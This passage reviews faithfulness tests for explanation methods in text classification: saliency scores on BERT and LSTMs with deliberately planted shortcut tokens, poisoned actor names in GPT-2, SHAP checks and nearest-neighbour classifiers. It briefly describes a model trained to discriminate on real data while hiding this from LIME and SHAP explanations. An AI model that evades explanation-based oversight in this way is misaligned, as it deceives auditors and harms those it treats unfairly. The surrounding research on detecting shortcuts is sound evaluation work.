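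They did this with SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not toxic. They trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM on each of the nine mixtures. The LSTM was much like the BiLSTM with attention from the 2019 dispute.

They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained the shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Classifiers of the same design trained on the original data reached only 50%, which is chance level. The rest of the text did not indicate the label, so a classifier could only get close to 100% by using the planted tokens. On the ordinary test sets, training on the planted data lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts, so a developer who looked only at those results would have noticed nothing wrong.

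A faithful saliency score should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top. Bastings and colleagues measured this in two ways. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top k tokens, where k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so its best possible value is k.

### Which scores found the tokens

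The table gives precision, with mean rank in brackets. The integrated gradients results use the masked-word baseline for BERT and the unknown-word baseline for the LSTM. The LIME results use 3,000 altered copies of each text. The random ranking comes from the LSTM experiments.

| Model and score | SST2, single token | SST2, in context | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
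|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 (17) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (106) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 (2) | 0.58 (14) | 0.71 (5) | 0.99 (1) | 0.64 (109) | 0.61 (83) |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) |
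| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 (1) | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 (1) | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 (1) | 0.88 (6) | 0.71 (12) | 1.00 (1) | 0.71 (113) | 0.81 (89) |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) |
| Random ranking | 0.06 (11) | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) |

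The gradient norm was clearly the best choice for BERT, although other researchers had called it unsuitable because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. For the LSTM, the same score usually found only one of two planted tokens, and its precision for a single token on toxic comments was 0.37. Gradient times input worked well in most LSTM settings but poorly for BERT.

When gradient times input failed on BERT, it often singled out the right token but gave it the wrong sign. On SST2 it ranked the single planted token first in 29% of sentences, yet the token's mean rank was 17. In the remaining sentences the token's rank must have averaged about 24, which is at or near the bottom, since an SST2 sentence has about 20 tokens. The same happened to the name "eastwood", which had the highest gradient norm in its sentence and the lowest gradient times input.

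Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged. That might explain why the norm works but not why gradient times input fails. It may fail because BERT rescales each word's vector to a standard size before its first layer. Gradient times input is meant to estimate the effect of shrinking that vector, but with rescaling, shrinking it hardly changes what the network receives.

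Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of taking its length (the norm), reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Positive and negative numbers cancel in an average, so in the made-up example above "superb" and "but" would both score 0.5. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, working at the same time, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

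The precision of integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, it had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine datasets, and increasing the number of interpolation points from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. With the padding marker as the baseline, and when f was a probability, precision on the ordered pair in SST2 was 0.10, no better than random. Using a probability for f also lowered precision with the masked-word baseline, from 0.70 to 0.28 on toxic comments with a single planted token.

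Saliency scores can find lexical shortcuts, and in BERT the gradient norm found nearly all of them. But a developer can't assume that a score that works on one model will work on another, or that it will find two planted tokens because it finds one. The results also come from a single training run per setting, on English texts with two labels. The protocol is more transferable, since a developer can repeat it on their own model with the kind of shortcut they suspect.

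### What a perfect highlight leaves out

A score with perfect precision on the ordered pair would highlight A and B both in negative texts, where A comes first, and in positive texts, where B comes first. Since the same two tokens are highlighted in both cases, readers would have to compare many texts and think of order as a possibility to discover the rule. The tokens stand out in this experiment because they are invented, but in real reviews they would be ordinary words among other highlighted words.

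Highlights on tokens A and C also look the same whether A matters only in the presence of C or each token pushes the label in the same direction on its own. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that saliency scores don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between words, and they restricted their test to lexical shortcuts partly for this reason.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show a negative IMDB review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Several methods highlight "positive" or a word near it, which a reader would take as evidence against the negative label. Huang and Chan's own method highlights the whole phrase, which helps, but the reader still has to work out that "little" reverses "positive".

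### Actor names as shortcuts

Invented tokens make a clean test but don't much resemble the shortcuts that occur in practice. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as shortcuts. They trained GPT-2, an older language model that reads text from left to right, to classify short passages from IMDB reviews. In a small share of the training reviews, they replaced the actors' names so that one actor always appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones.

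About 72 such reviews among nearly 25,000 were enough to mislead the classifier. Putting the "bad" actor in positive test reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor in negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut name, the classifier misclassified every review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Even when a name matched its label only 80% of the time and appeared in 0.1% of the training data, accuracy dropped by 4%.

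Eshuijs and colleagues then scored the name in each positive review twice, once with the bad actor and once with a random name in the same place. A useful saliency score should be clearly higher for the bad actor. LIME separated the two much better than integrated gradients did, but it needed 3,000 runs of the model per review.

They also proposed a score that needs only one run. For the attention heads that most affect the label, it multiplies the attention weight on a word by how far the information read from that position favours one label over the other. The same kind of product worked best in the dispute over attention. The score matched LIME at ranking the shortcut names above random names, and it left a wider gap between the two groups. Switching off the heads it had identified reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6. This is better evidence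 than a highlight because it shows that those heads produced much of the error.

Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their score. When GPT-2 reads a passage properly, it may collect the overall verdict at the last token, such as a full stop, and the score would then highlight that token.

In all of these tests, the experimenter already knows where to look. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, compared scores for a name they had chosen. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut to look for has a harder task, since an actor's name among a dozen highlighted words may not look suspicious.

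### Texts unlike anything in training

LIME and many tests of faithfulness rely on removing words. A classifier trained on film reviews has had no reason to learn a sensible response to the fragments this can leave, such as "Slow, but the last is". If the output changes, the missing word may have been important, or the classifier may be reacting to a strange input, which researchers call out-of-distribution.

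*Robust Infidelity* (2023) measured how masking words shifts a text classifier's embeddings, and showed that the change is visible inside the model. It also found that repeatedly masking the highest-scoring words can closely resemble an adversarial attack, a search for small edits that make a model fail. A large drop in the output may then show that the classifier is fragile, which is not evidence for the explanation.

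LIME's results in the planted-shortcut test show how much the method of removing words can matter. On BERT, with the token in context on SST2, LIME had a precision of 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word marker and 0.62 when it used the masked-word marker. Bastings and colleagues suggest the reason is that BERT had seen the unknown-word marker while learning the task but not the masked-word marker. Their check of the classifiers doesn't have this problem, because the training data also contained texts with planted tokens.

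Sarpong and Commey describe a more worrying consequence, citing work by Slack and colleagues. Someone can train a model that discriminates on real data but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so both methods produce explanations that hide the discrimination.

One remedy is to delete the highest-scoring words from the training data, train a new classifier, and see whether its accuracy falls more than after random deletions. The new classifier has learned from texts with gaps, but this method requires a full training run for every comparison, and it tests a different classifier from the one whose prediction needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a method that needs less computation: masking words in half of each batch of texts while the model learns its task. The model is then used to masked texts, so researchers can test explanations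 of that same model by masking words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. According to the paper, gradient scores fail the first condition because the slope at one point doesn't predict the effect of removing a whole word, and scores from altered texts fail the second because the model wasn't trained on such alterations.

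### When methods agree and are still wrong

The scores in the "eastwood" example disagree, and it's tempting to think that agreement would settle the matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give good reason to doubt this. SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Imagine adding the parts of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the output changes when part i arrives. The score is the average change:

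φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)], summed over all n! orders

Here v is the output when only the listed parts are present, and Pᵢ is the set of parts added before i. In the product x₁x₂ above, an absent part counts as zero, so whichever part is added second accounts for the entire change in output, and each part gets 0.5 on average.

Xie and Al-Moubayed scored GPT-2's internal features rather than words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained small classifiers on these features to predict the sentiment of SST2 sentences, and applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to the classifiers. Then they changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on how likely GPT-2 was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

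For a small classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. They correlated much less with the size of the measured effects, at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. Their correlations with the direction of the effects (towards "wonderful" or "awful") were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

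The three methods are algebraically the same for a linear function, so they agree perfectly on the linear classifier. Yet their scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, compared with 0.41 for the classifier's plain weights.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP gave a changed feature a higher score than an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one sentiment word in a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

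This is weaker evidence against highlighted words than it may seem. The scores explain the small classifiers, but the measured effects are on GPT-2's next word, so a score could describe a small classifier perfectly and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people use such features to draw conclusions about the language model. The result on agreement doesn't depend on this choice, since three methods with similar assumptions can agree just because they share them.

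### Saliency in larger language models

Many newer classifiers are decoder-only language models, like GPT-2 but far larger. They receive a review in a prompt and produce its label as the next word. Huang and Chan tested saliency scores on two of them, Llama with eight billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion. They set word vectors to zero at random, with each word's chance of being kept depending on its score, and measured how much the model's output changed.

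Huang and Chan first found a flaw in an earlier version of this test. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scoring got 0.132 for how well the kept words preserved the output, while integrated gradients got 0.089. Random scoring gave words higher saliency scores on average, so it kept about 80 words, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. They therefore adjusted the saliency scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words.

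After this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output. On SST2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't say whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs the surrounding words to do the task at all. The methods did worse on SST2 in the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words. For one of the two models, removing words by random scores changed the output more than using any method's scores. For the other, only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, by 0.315 to 0.312. They acknowledge that setting vectors to zero still produces unnatural inputs, so part of these poor results may be due to the test itself.

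*ICE* (2026), an evaluation of seven language models, found across several languages that an explanation's rating depends on how the experimenter removes words. Whether gradient scores or attention did better also varied. For one model in French, gradient scores reached 73.4% on *ICE*'s measure of faithfulness and attention 59.6%, while for another in German attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7% to 80.4%. Long texts made the test much less sensitive, with differences of up to 11.8% on SST2 but less than 2.1% on IMDB, which has longer texts.

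## Deep k-nearest neighbours: the same retrieved texts as voters and as after-the-fact illustrations

Saliency scores cover only the words in the input, not the labelled texts from which the classifier learned. A network produces a vector for each text at each layer, so a program can easily find the training texts whose vectors are similar to the input's. Researchers have used these neighbours both to choose the label and to illustrate a label that a softmax classifier had already chosen.

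### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, changed how a trained network predicts without changing its weights. Training goes ahead as usual, with a softmax classifier on top. The program then runs all the training items through the network again and stores each layer's output with the item's label. For a new input, it finds the k nearest stored vectors at each layer separately and counts the labels that speak against each candidate label j:

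α(x, j) = Σ (number of neighbours at layer l whose label is not j), summed over all layers l

This count is the nonconformity of the input with label j. Conformity is the share of neighbours that do carry the predicted label.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so the film review "Slow start, but the last hour is superb" gets 15 neighbours. Two are positive at the first layer, four at the second and five at the third. That makes 11 positive and 4 negative neighbours. The nonconformity is 4 for the positive label and 11 for the negative one, and the conformity of a positive prediction is 11/15, or 0.73.

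To judge whether 4 is a lot, Papernot and McDaniel compute the same count for a calibration set of labelled items that the network did not train on. The score of label j is the share of calibration items whose nonconformity with their correct label is at least α(x, j). If 30 of 100 calibration reviews have a count of 4 or more, and 2 have a count of 11 or more, positive scores 0.30 and negative 0.02. The method predicts the label with the highest score, here positive. Its confidence is one minus the second-highest score, or 0.98, and its credibility is the highest score, 0.30. So the review is very unlikely to be negative, but 70% of the calibration reviews had better support in the training data.

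A label with fewer opposing neighbours always scores at least as high as one with more. Apart from ties, the method therefore predicts the label that is most common among the neighbours from all layers combined, and the calibration set affects only the two measures of certainty.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on images, with k = 75. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the softmax classifier's on three datasets. They also gave pictures of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits. The average credibility was 6%, while the softmax classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%.

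Papernot and McDaniel demonstrated interpretability differently, using neighbours chosen after the prediction. The image classifier ResNet had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten neighbours shown are basketball players, seven black and three white, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. These neighbours suggest that the ball contributed to the label, perhaps along with skin colour. But Papernot and McDaniel took them only from the last hidden layer and only from the class that ResNet had already predicted. Images selected this way all share the predicted label, so they cannot count against the prediction or change it. Cropping out the ball changed the label to "racket", which is better evidence that the ball contributed.

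### The vote applied to text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the method to text classification in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. (Eric Wallace was not part of the attention dispute.) They used a BiLSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), and turned each layer's output into one fixed-length vector by either keeping the final hidden state or taking the largest value in each dimension. Their datasets cover film-review sentences (SST), customer reviews (CR), question types (TREC), opinion polarity (MPQA) and subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

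| Model and last step | SST | CR | TREC | MPQA | SUBJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 86.7 | 82.7 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 94.8 |
| BiLSTM, neighbours | 86.6 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| CNN, softmax | 85.7 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| CNN, neighbours | 85.8 | 83.4 | 92.4 | 88.7 | 93.1 |

The vote never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. On a sixth dataset, SNLI, the BiLSTM reached 81.2% with the softmax classifier and 81.0% with the vote. For these models, at least, the softmax layer was not necessary for accuracy.

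The vote was less successful as an explanation. With 75 neighbours at each of the BiLSTM's five layers, 375 retrieved items decide a single label, although the same text can appear at several layers. Wallace and colleagues also report finding no training texts that made sense to a person as explanations for SST or SNLI. Listing the neighbours is a faithful explanation because they produced the prediction, but a reader learns little from them.

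The vote also depends on which labels the neighbours have. Papernot and McDaniel store the labels from the training data, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe storing the network's own predictions for the training texts. These are the same when the network has learned the given label. If an annotator mislabelled a text and the network did not reproduce the mistake, a vote over predicted labels would hide the mistake from the reader.

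### Leaving out words and recounting

Since the neighbours were hard to read, Wallace and colleagues used the vote to produce word highlights instead. The usual leave-one-out score is the drop in the softmax classifier's probability when a word is missing. They replaced the probability with conformity:

sᵢ = conformity(x) − conformity(x without word i)

In the example above, if removing "superb" leaves only 6 positive neighbours out of 15, the word scores (11 − 6)/15, or 0.33. If removing "hour" brings in different neighbours with the same labels, "hour" scores exactly 0. A softmax probability would usually change a little in both cases.

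This probably explains why their highlights were sparse. SST sentences average 20 words, of which conformity highlighted 3.65, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for gradient times input. The drawback is that a review expressing praise in four different ways may get no highlights at all, because removing any one of them leaves the neighbours' labels unchanged.

The methods also differed on words whose meaning depends on context. One test sentence calls an actor "talented and terribly charismatic", and both standard scores, gradient and ordinary leave-one-out, treated "terribly" as evidence against the positive label. To see whether this was typical, Wallace and colleagues made 66 positive sentences containing phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 by gradient and 1.68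 by ordinary leave-one-out, compared with 7.9 by conformity.

Wallace and colleagues see this as a more precise explanation. It is certainly more plausible, but the standard scores describe the softmax classifier, while conformity describes the vote. If the softmax probability rises when "terribly" is removed, a negative score for the word is correct. The experiment may therefore show that the vote handles "terribly" better, which would be a reason to prefer the vote as a classifier, but not to use its highlights to explain the softmax classifier.

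The highlights are also post-hoc, even though the vote is ante-hoc, because the model does not need them to predict. The shortened sentences can be as unnatural for this model as for any other.

### What the annotators left behind

SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. The first sentence, the premise, describes a scene, and the classifier predicts whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the hypotheses often repeated themselves, such as by writing that someone was sleeping to produce a contradiction, so a model can do fairly well from the hypothesis alone. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts, and they can serve as shortcuts.

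Wallace and colleagues took 15 of the words that Gururangan and colleagues had listed as most strongly associated with each label, and checked how high each ranked among the words of the sentences in which it occurred. "Nobody" ranked first every time by both leave-one-out scores, conformity and softmax probability. The other 14 all ranked higher by conformity. "Tall", which is associated with the neutral label, had an average rank of 1.09 by conformity and 2.61 by softmax probability. For "no", which is associated with contradiction, the average ranks were 2.53 and 5.74.

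For a premise about a man in a blue shirt, the model wrongly judged that "a man is wearing a black shirt" follows. Conformity gave high importance to "wearing" when the colour should have mattered, which helps diagnose the error. But the rankings are weaker evidence than the planted shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues, because nobody knew how much either classifier relied on the listed words. The vote may rely on them more than the other classifier does.

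### Neighbours of a fine-tuned BERT

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, kept the softmax classifier for making predictions and used neighbours to study it. They fine-tuned BERT and its variant RoBERTa on sentence pairs and stored the embedding of each training text. They rescaled each dimension of these embeddings to have the same mean and spread across the training set, so that no single dimension would dominate the distances.

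Rajani and colleagues use a sample of 1,666 SNLI pairs for most of their analysis. In one case, the premise was that a man in a white and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis was that his feet are off the ground. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all mentioned coloured clothes or objects. They suspected that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction and checked with LIME, which gave the colour words high scores.

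The neighbours helped here by suggesting which shortcut to look for, which highlights do not do. The check with LIME was still needed, because coloured clothes are common in SNLI and a person can find a pattern in almost any four texts.

Rajani and colleagues then trained BERT on an augmented set, in which people had minimally edited the sentence pairs to change their labels. BERT classified the jumping man example correctly, but it now misclassified a neutral pair whose hypothesis ends in "not". The neighbours were mostly contradictions and all contained "not", which suggested that BERT was relying on that word, and LIME again supported the suspicion. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation had dropped by 10%, so the edits that removed one shortcut had introduced another.

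To test whether the retrieved texts matter to the classifier, they removed the 10% of training pairs that came up most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random pairs. The most frequent neighbours are therefore important to BERT's performance as a group, but this does not show whether four particular neighbours caused a given prediction.

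They also used neighbours to find labelling errors. After deliberately mislabelling 10% of the training pairs, they compared BERT's prediction for each pair in a separate development set with the label of its nearest training pair. When the two differed, they flagged the training pair. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the planted errors. Checking the training pairs in order of how badly BERT fitted them found as many errors only after about 65% of the data. The method works only because the neighbours don't affect the prediction. A vote with k = 1 would always predict the nearest neighbour's label, so there would be no differences to flag.

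### One review, two answers

A made-up example shows how predictions change when the neighbours' votes determine the label. Suppose each text's embedding has two numbers, and the softmax classifier has weights (2, 0) for positive and (−2, 0) for negative. The second number, which is high for texts about slow pacing, doesn't affect the classifier's prediction.

| Text | Embedding | Label | Distance from the new review |
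|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start, but the last hour is superb | (0.3, 2.0) | to be predicted | – |
| Slow start, and it never recovers | (−0.1, 2.0) | negative | 0.40 |
| Slow from beginning to end | (−0.2, 2.1) | negative | 0.51 |
| Slow, but worth the wait | (0.5, 2.6) | positive | 0.63 |
| A superb final hour | (0.4, 0.5) | positive | 1.50 |

The softmax classifier scores the new review 0.6 for positive and −0.6 for negative, which gives positive a probability of 0.77. With k = 3, the neighbours vote two to one for negative. Both results are computed correctly, and the softmax classifier gives all four stored texts the right label.

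If the system predicts by vote, the two texts about slow films are the reason for its answer, and changing the label of either one would make the answer positive. The same change has no effect if the system predicts with the softmax classifier. In that case, the two texts show only that the encoder has placed the review among complaints about pacing. This may be a reason to distrust the positive label, but it doesn't explain how the classifier arrived at it.

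Selecting neighbours from the predicted class, as in the basketball demonstration, would hide the conflict. The reader would see "Slow, but worth the wait" and "A superb final hour", both of which seem to support the answer.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call the use of neighbours as after-the-fact illustrations post-hoc explanation-by-example. They surveyed "twin-systems", in which a network predicts and a separate nearest-neighbour module explains, and excluded systems whose neighbours make the prediction. They left open whether deep k-nearest neighbours counts as a twin-system. Papernot and McDaniel's own paper seems to support both answers, since the neighbours decide the label in the algorithm but only illustrate it in the ResNet demonstration.

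*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) recommends multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight for the predicted class before measuring distance, so that the twin's neighbours better reflect the classifier's arithmetic. In the example, this removes the second number. The three nearest texts are then the two positive ones and "Slow start, and it never recovers", so the majority agrees with the softmax classifier. The classifier still doesn't use these neighbours to make its prediction.

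In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) found that, in small BiLSTM classifiers, the nearest training text in the last hidden layer had the label the classifier predicted for 89% of TREC questions and 84% of AG News articles. A vote among several neighbours might disagree with the classifier less often than a single neighbour.

Hanawa and colleagues treat every mismatch as a failure, because a user who sees one may stop trusting a correct prediction. They recommend comparing texts by the gradients of the training loss, which gave matching labels essentially every time on both datasets. But the gradient for the new text is computed using the predicted label. They show that, for a linear classifier, the measure is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the prediction errors, and the second factor is never negative when the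 labels match. The agreement is therefore partly built in, and users lose the conflicting neighbours that would have served as a warning.

### Neighbours with a partial say

Rajani and colleagues also let the neighbours decide some cases. When BERT's highest probability is above a threshold, its prediction stands. Otherwise the system uses a vote in which closer neighbours count for more:

p(y) = Σ exp(−dᵢ/T) over neighbours labelled y, divided by Σ exp(−dⱼ/T) over all k neighbours

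Here d is the squared distance and T controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. On ANLI, a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa. On the small SNLI sample, accuracy hardly changed.

The threshold for BERT was 0.74 on that SNLI sample and 0.95 on ANLI. With a threshold of 0.74, the film review's score of 0.77 would be high enough to keep the model's answer, which is positive. With 0.95, the neighbours' vote would replace that answer with negative. The same three texts would illustrate the answer in the first case and determine it in the second, so a user has to know which branch the system took.

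Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, use the neighbours to adjust only the probability. Their method multiplies all the softmax classifier's scores by one number, which is larger when the neighbours are close and carry the predicted label. The order of the labels stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together when support is weak. In the example, multiplying the scores by 0.5 would lower the probability of positive from 0.77 to 0.65. On IMDB reviews, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy shrank from 4.42 percentage points to 0.95, and to 1.33 when the method used only the neighbours' distances. The neighbours can therefore give an ante-hoc explanation of why the system is only 65% sure, but the reason for the label is still in the softmax classifier's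 weights.

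## A classifier that predicts by majority vote over retrieved texts

Rajani and colleagues used the neighbours to choose the label only when BERT was unsure. Halder and colleagues' classifier has no softmax layer and predicts every label by a nearest-neighbour vote. Papernot and McDaniel had added a vote to networks trained with a softmax classifier, whereas Halder and colleagues trained BERT for the vote by teaching it to place texts with the same label close together.

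### Training on pairs of texts

The training program draws pairs of labelled texts at random and passes each pair through two paired BERT encoders, which give the embeddings u and v. It then computes their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This depends only on the angle between the embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The target t is 1 if the two texts share a label and 0 if they don't, and the loss is the squared error:

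L = (cos(u, v) − t)², averaged over the pairs

Suppose the embeddings of two film reviews are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If both reviews are positive, the loss is 0.0016 and training barely moves the embeddings. If one is positive and the other negative, the loss is 0.92 and training changes the encoder to move the embeddings apart.

Sampling is necessary because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type of answer, has 5,452 training questions, which form nearly 15 million pairs.

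The loss depends on whether two labels are the same, but not on what they are. An encoder trained this way produces no labels and has no weights set aside for "positive" or "negative". The specific labels matter only after training, when they are stored in the index and counted in the vote.

### Accuracy without a softmax layer

On six datasets, Halder and colleagues compared this classifier with a BERT model that had an ordinary softmax layer. On TREC-6, which uses TREC's six coarse labels, the voting classifier reached an accuracy of 0.9706 and the softmax classifier 0.9626. On Yelp reviews, the softmax classifier was slightly more accurate, at 0.6972 compared with 0.6916. The researchers conclude that voting does not reduce overall accuracy.

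Both differences are small. TREC has 500 test questions, so the vote's advantage there is about four questions. Wallace and colleagues had found similarly small differences for BiLSTMs and convolutional networks, although those networks had not learned to bring texts with the same label together.

Nearest-neighbour classification has also performed well against large language models. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten language models on eight classification tasks, including film reviews, toxic comments and customers' questions to a bank. The embedding models classified by nearest neighbours and the language models by following a prompt. The best embedding model averaged 90.8% and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.2%. Running the full benchmark, which also includes other kinds of task, cost $0.14 with that embedding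 model and $154 with Gemini.

The comparison is uneven because the nearest-neighbour classifiers could search a labelled training set, while the language models received no labelled examples. El Assadi and colleagues chose this set-up because people often turn to language models when they have few labels. Their results suggest that, when labels are plentiful, a voting classifier chosen for its explanations can still perform well.

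### Six votes on a question about sales tax

One question Halder and colleagues discuss is "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" The dataset labels it ENTY, meaning the answer is an entity such as an animal, a colour or a product. The classifier predicted NUM, the label for questions whose answer is a number. Halder and colleagues print four of the question's neighbours, all labelled NUM.

They had selected k = 6 for TREC-6, so two more neighbours also voted. Those two could not have changed the result even if both carried ENTY, because four votes out of six are a majority. The four printed questions are therefore enough to explain the prediction, which is rarely true of four highlighted words.

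The evaluation counts this prediction as an error, although a sales tax is a percentage and NUM seems the better label. A softmax classifier might have made the same prediction, but a developer would have seen only a probability for NUM. With the voting classifier, the developer also sees that annotators gave NUM to the most similar questions, and can conclude that the label ENTY is probably wrong. Halder and colleagues present this kind of inspection as one of the method's main benefits. In DBpedia, a collection of short descriptions of people, places and other things, they found neighbours wrongly labelled "Plant".

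A wrong label on a neighbour is more serious than one on the input, because it counts as a vote towards the prediction. A developer can find which wrong labels contributed to a prediction by reading the neighbours, but this is not always practical. For Yelp, Halder and colleagues selected k = 95, so checking every neighbour would mean reading 95 texts for each prediction.

### What the vote guarantees

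The method guarantees only that, given the encoder, the index, k and a fixed rule for breaking ties, the neighbours' labels fully determine the prediction. If the tie rule uses distances, the labels and distances together determine it. The words of the question about sales tax, including "Minnesota", can affect the score for NUM only by changing which stored questions the search returns and how close they are.

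A softmax classifier has no such guarantee. In the earlier example of the slow film with a superb last hour, the softmax prediction differed from most of the neighbours' labels.

The vote can be used to answer two of the four questions someone might ask about a label. It fully shows what rule produced the label, but it shows which training texts mattered only for the final step. Any of the 5,452 training questions could have shaped the encoder, and the list of neighbours doesn't show which ones led it to place a question about tax among questions about numbers.

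The vote partly shows what would have changed the prediction. At least four of the six neighbours are labelled NUM, so relabelling one of them could at most produce a three-to-three tie. If the two unprinted neighbours are labelled ENTY, relabelling two of the NUM neighbours as ENTY would make ENTY win. As with any such vote, the neighbours do not show which words mattered or which rewording would have led to ENTY.

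Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, had described both the guarantee and its limit for a closely related model. In their classifier every training text votes, with a weight that falls with its distance from the input:

p(y) = Σ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²) over training texts labelled y, divided by the same sum over all training texts

Here h is the embedding of the input and hᵢ is that of training text i. Rajani and colleagues later used a similar formula, restricted to the k nearest texts, for their uncertain cases. Card and colleagues trained the encoder through this formula to make the weighted vote correct, whereas Halder and colleagues trained on pairs and chose k separately.

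Card and colleagues call the resulting explanation precise and complete, because the prediction is exactly a weighted sum of training labels. They acknowledge that it is still hard to explain why a particular training text received its weight. A complete explanation in their model would list the entire training set, but they found that a very small part of it often gives a close approximation. The vote with k = 6 needs no approximation, because texts outside the six have no weight.

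The unexplained step matters to users because, as *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, someone who can't understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation for the other. In the sales-tax example, most readers will supply their own reason for the similarity, which, as Poché and colleagues warned, may not be the encoder's. Finding the words that make two texts similar requires another method.

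One way to avoid the problem is to use a distance that people can check by hand. In *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier that ignores short words and defines the distance between two texts as one minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. With a single neighbour, its accuracy averaged 76.5% on seven topic-classification datasets, 11.6 percentage points below the 88.1% of fine-tuned BERT.

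### Ties

With k = 6 and six labels, as in TREC-6, a vote can tie 3–3, 2–2–2 or 2–2–1–1. The tie rule then chooses among the labels with the most votes.

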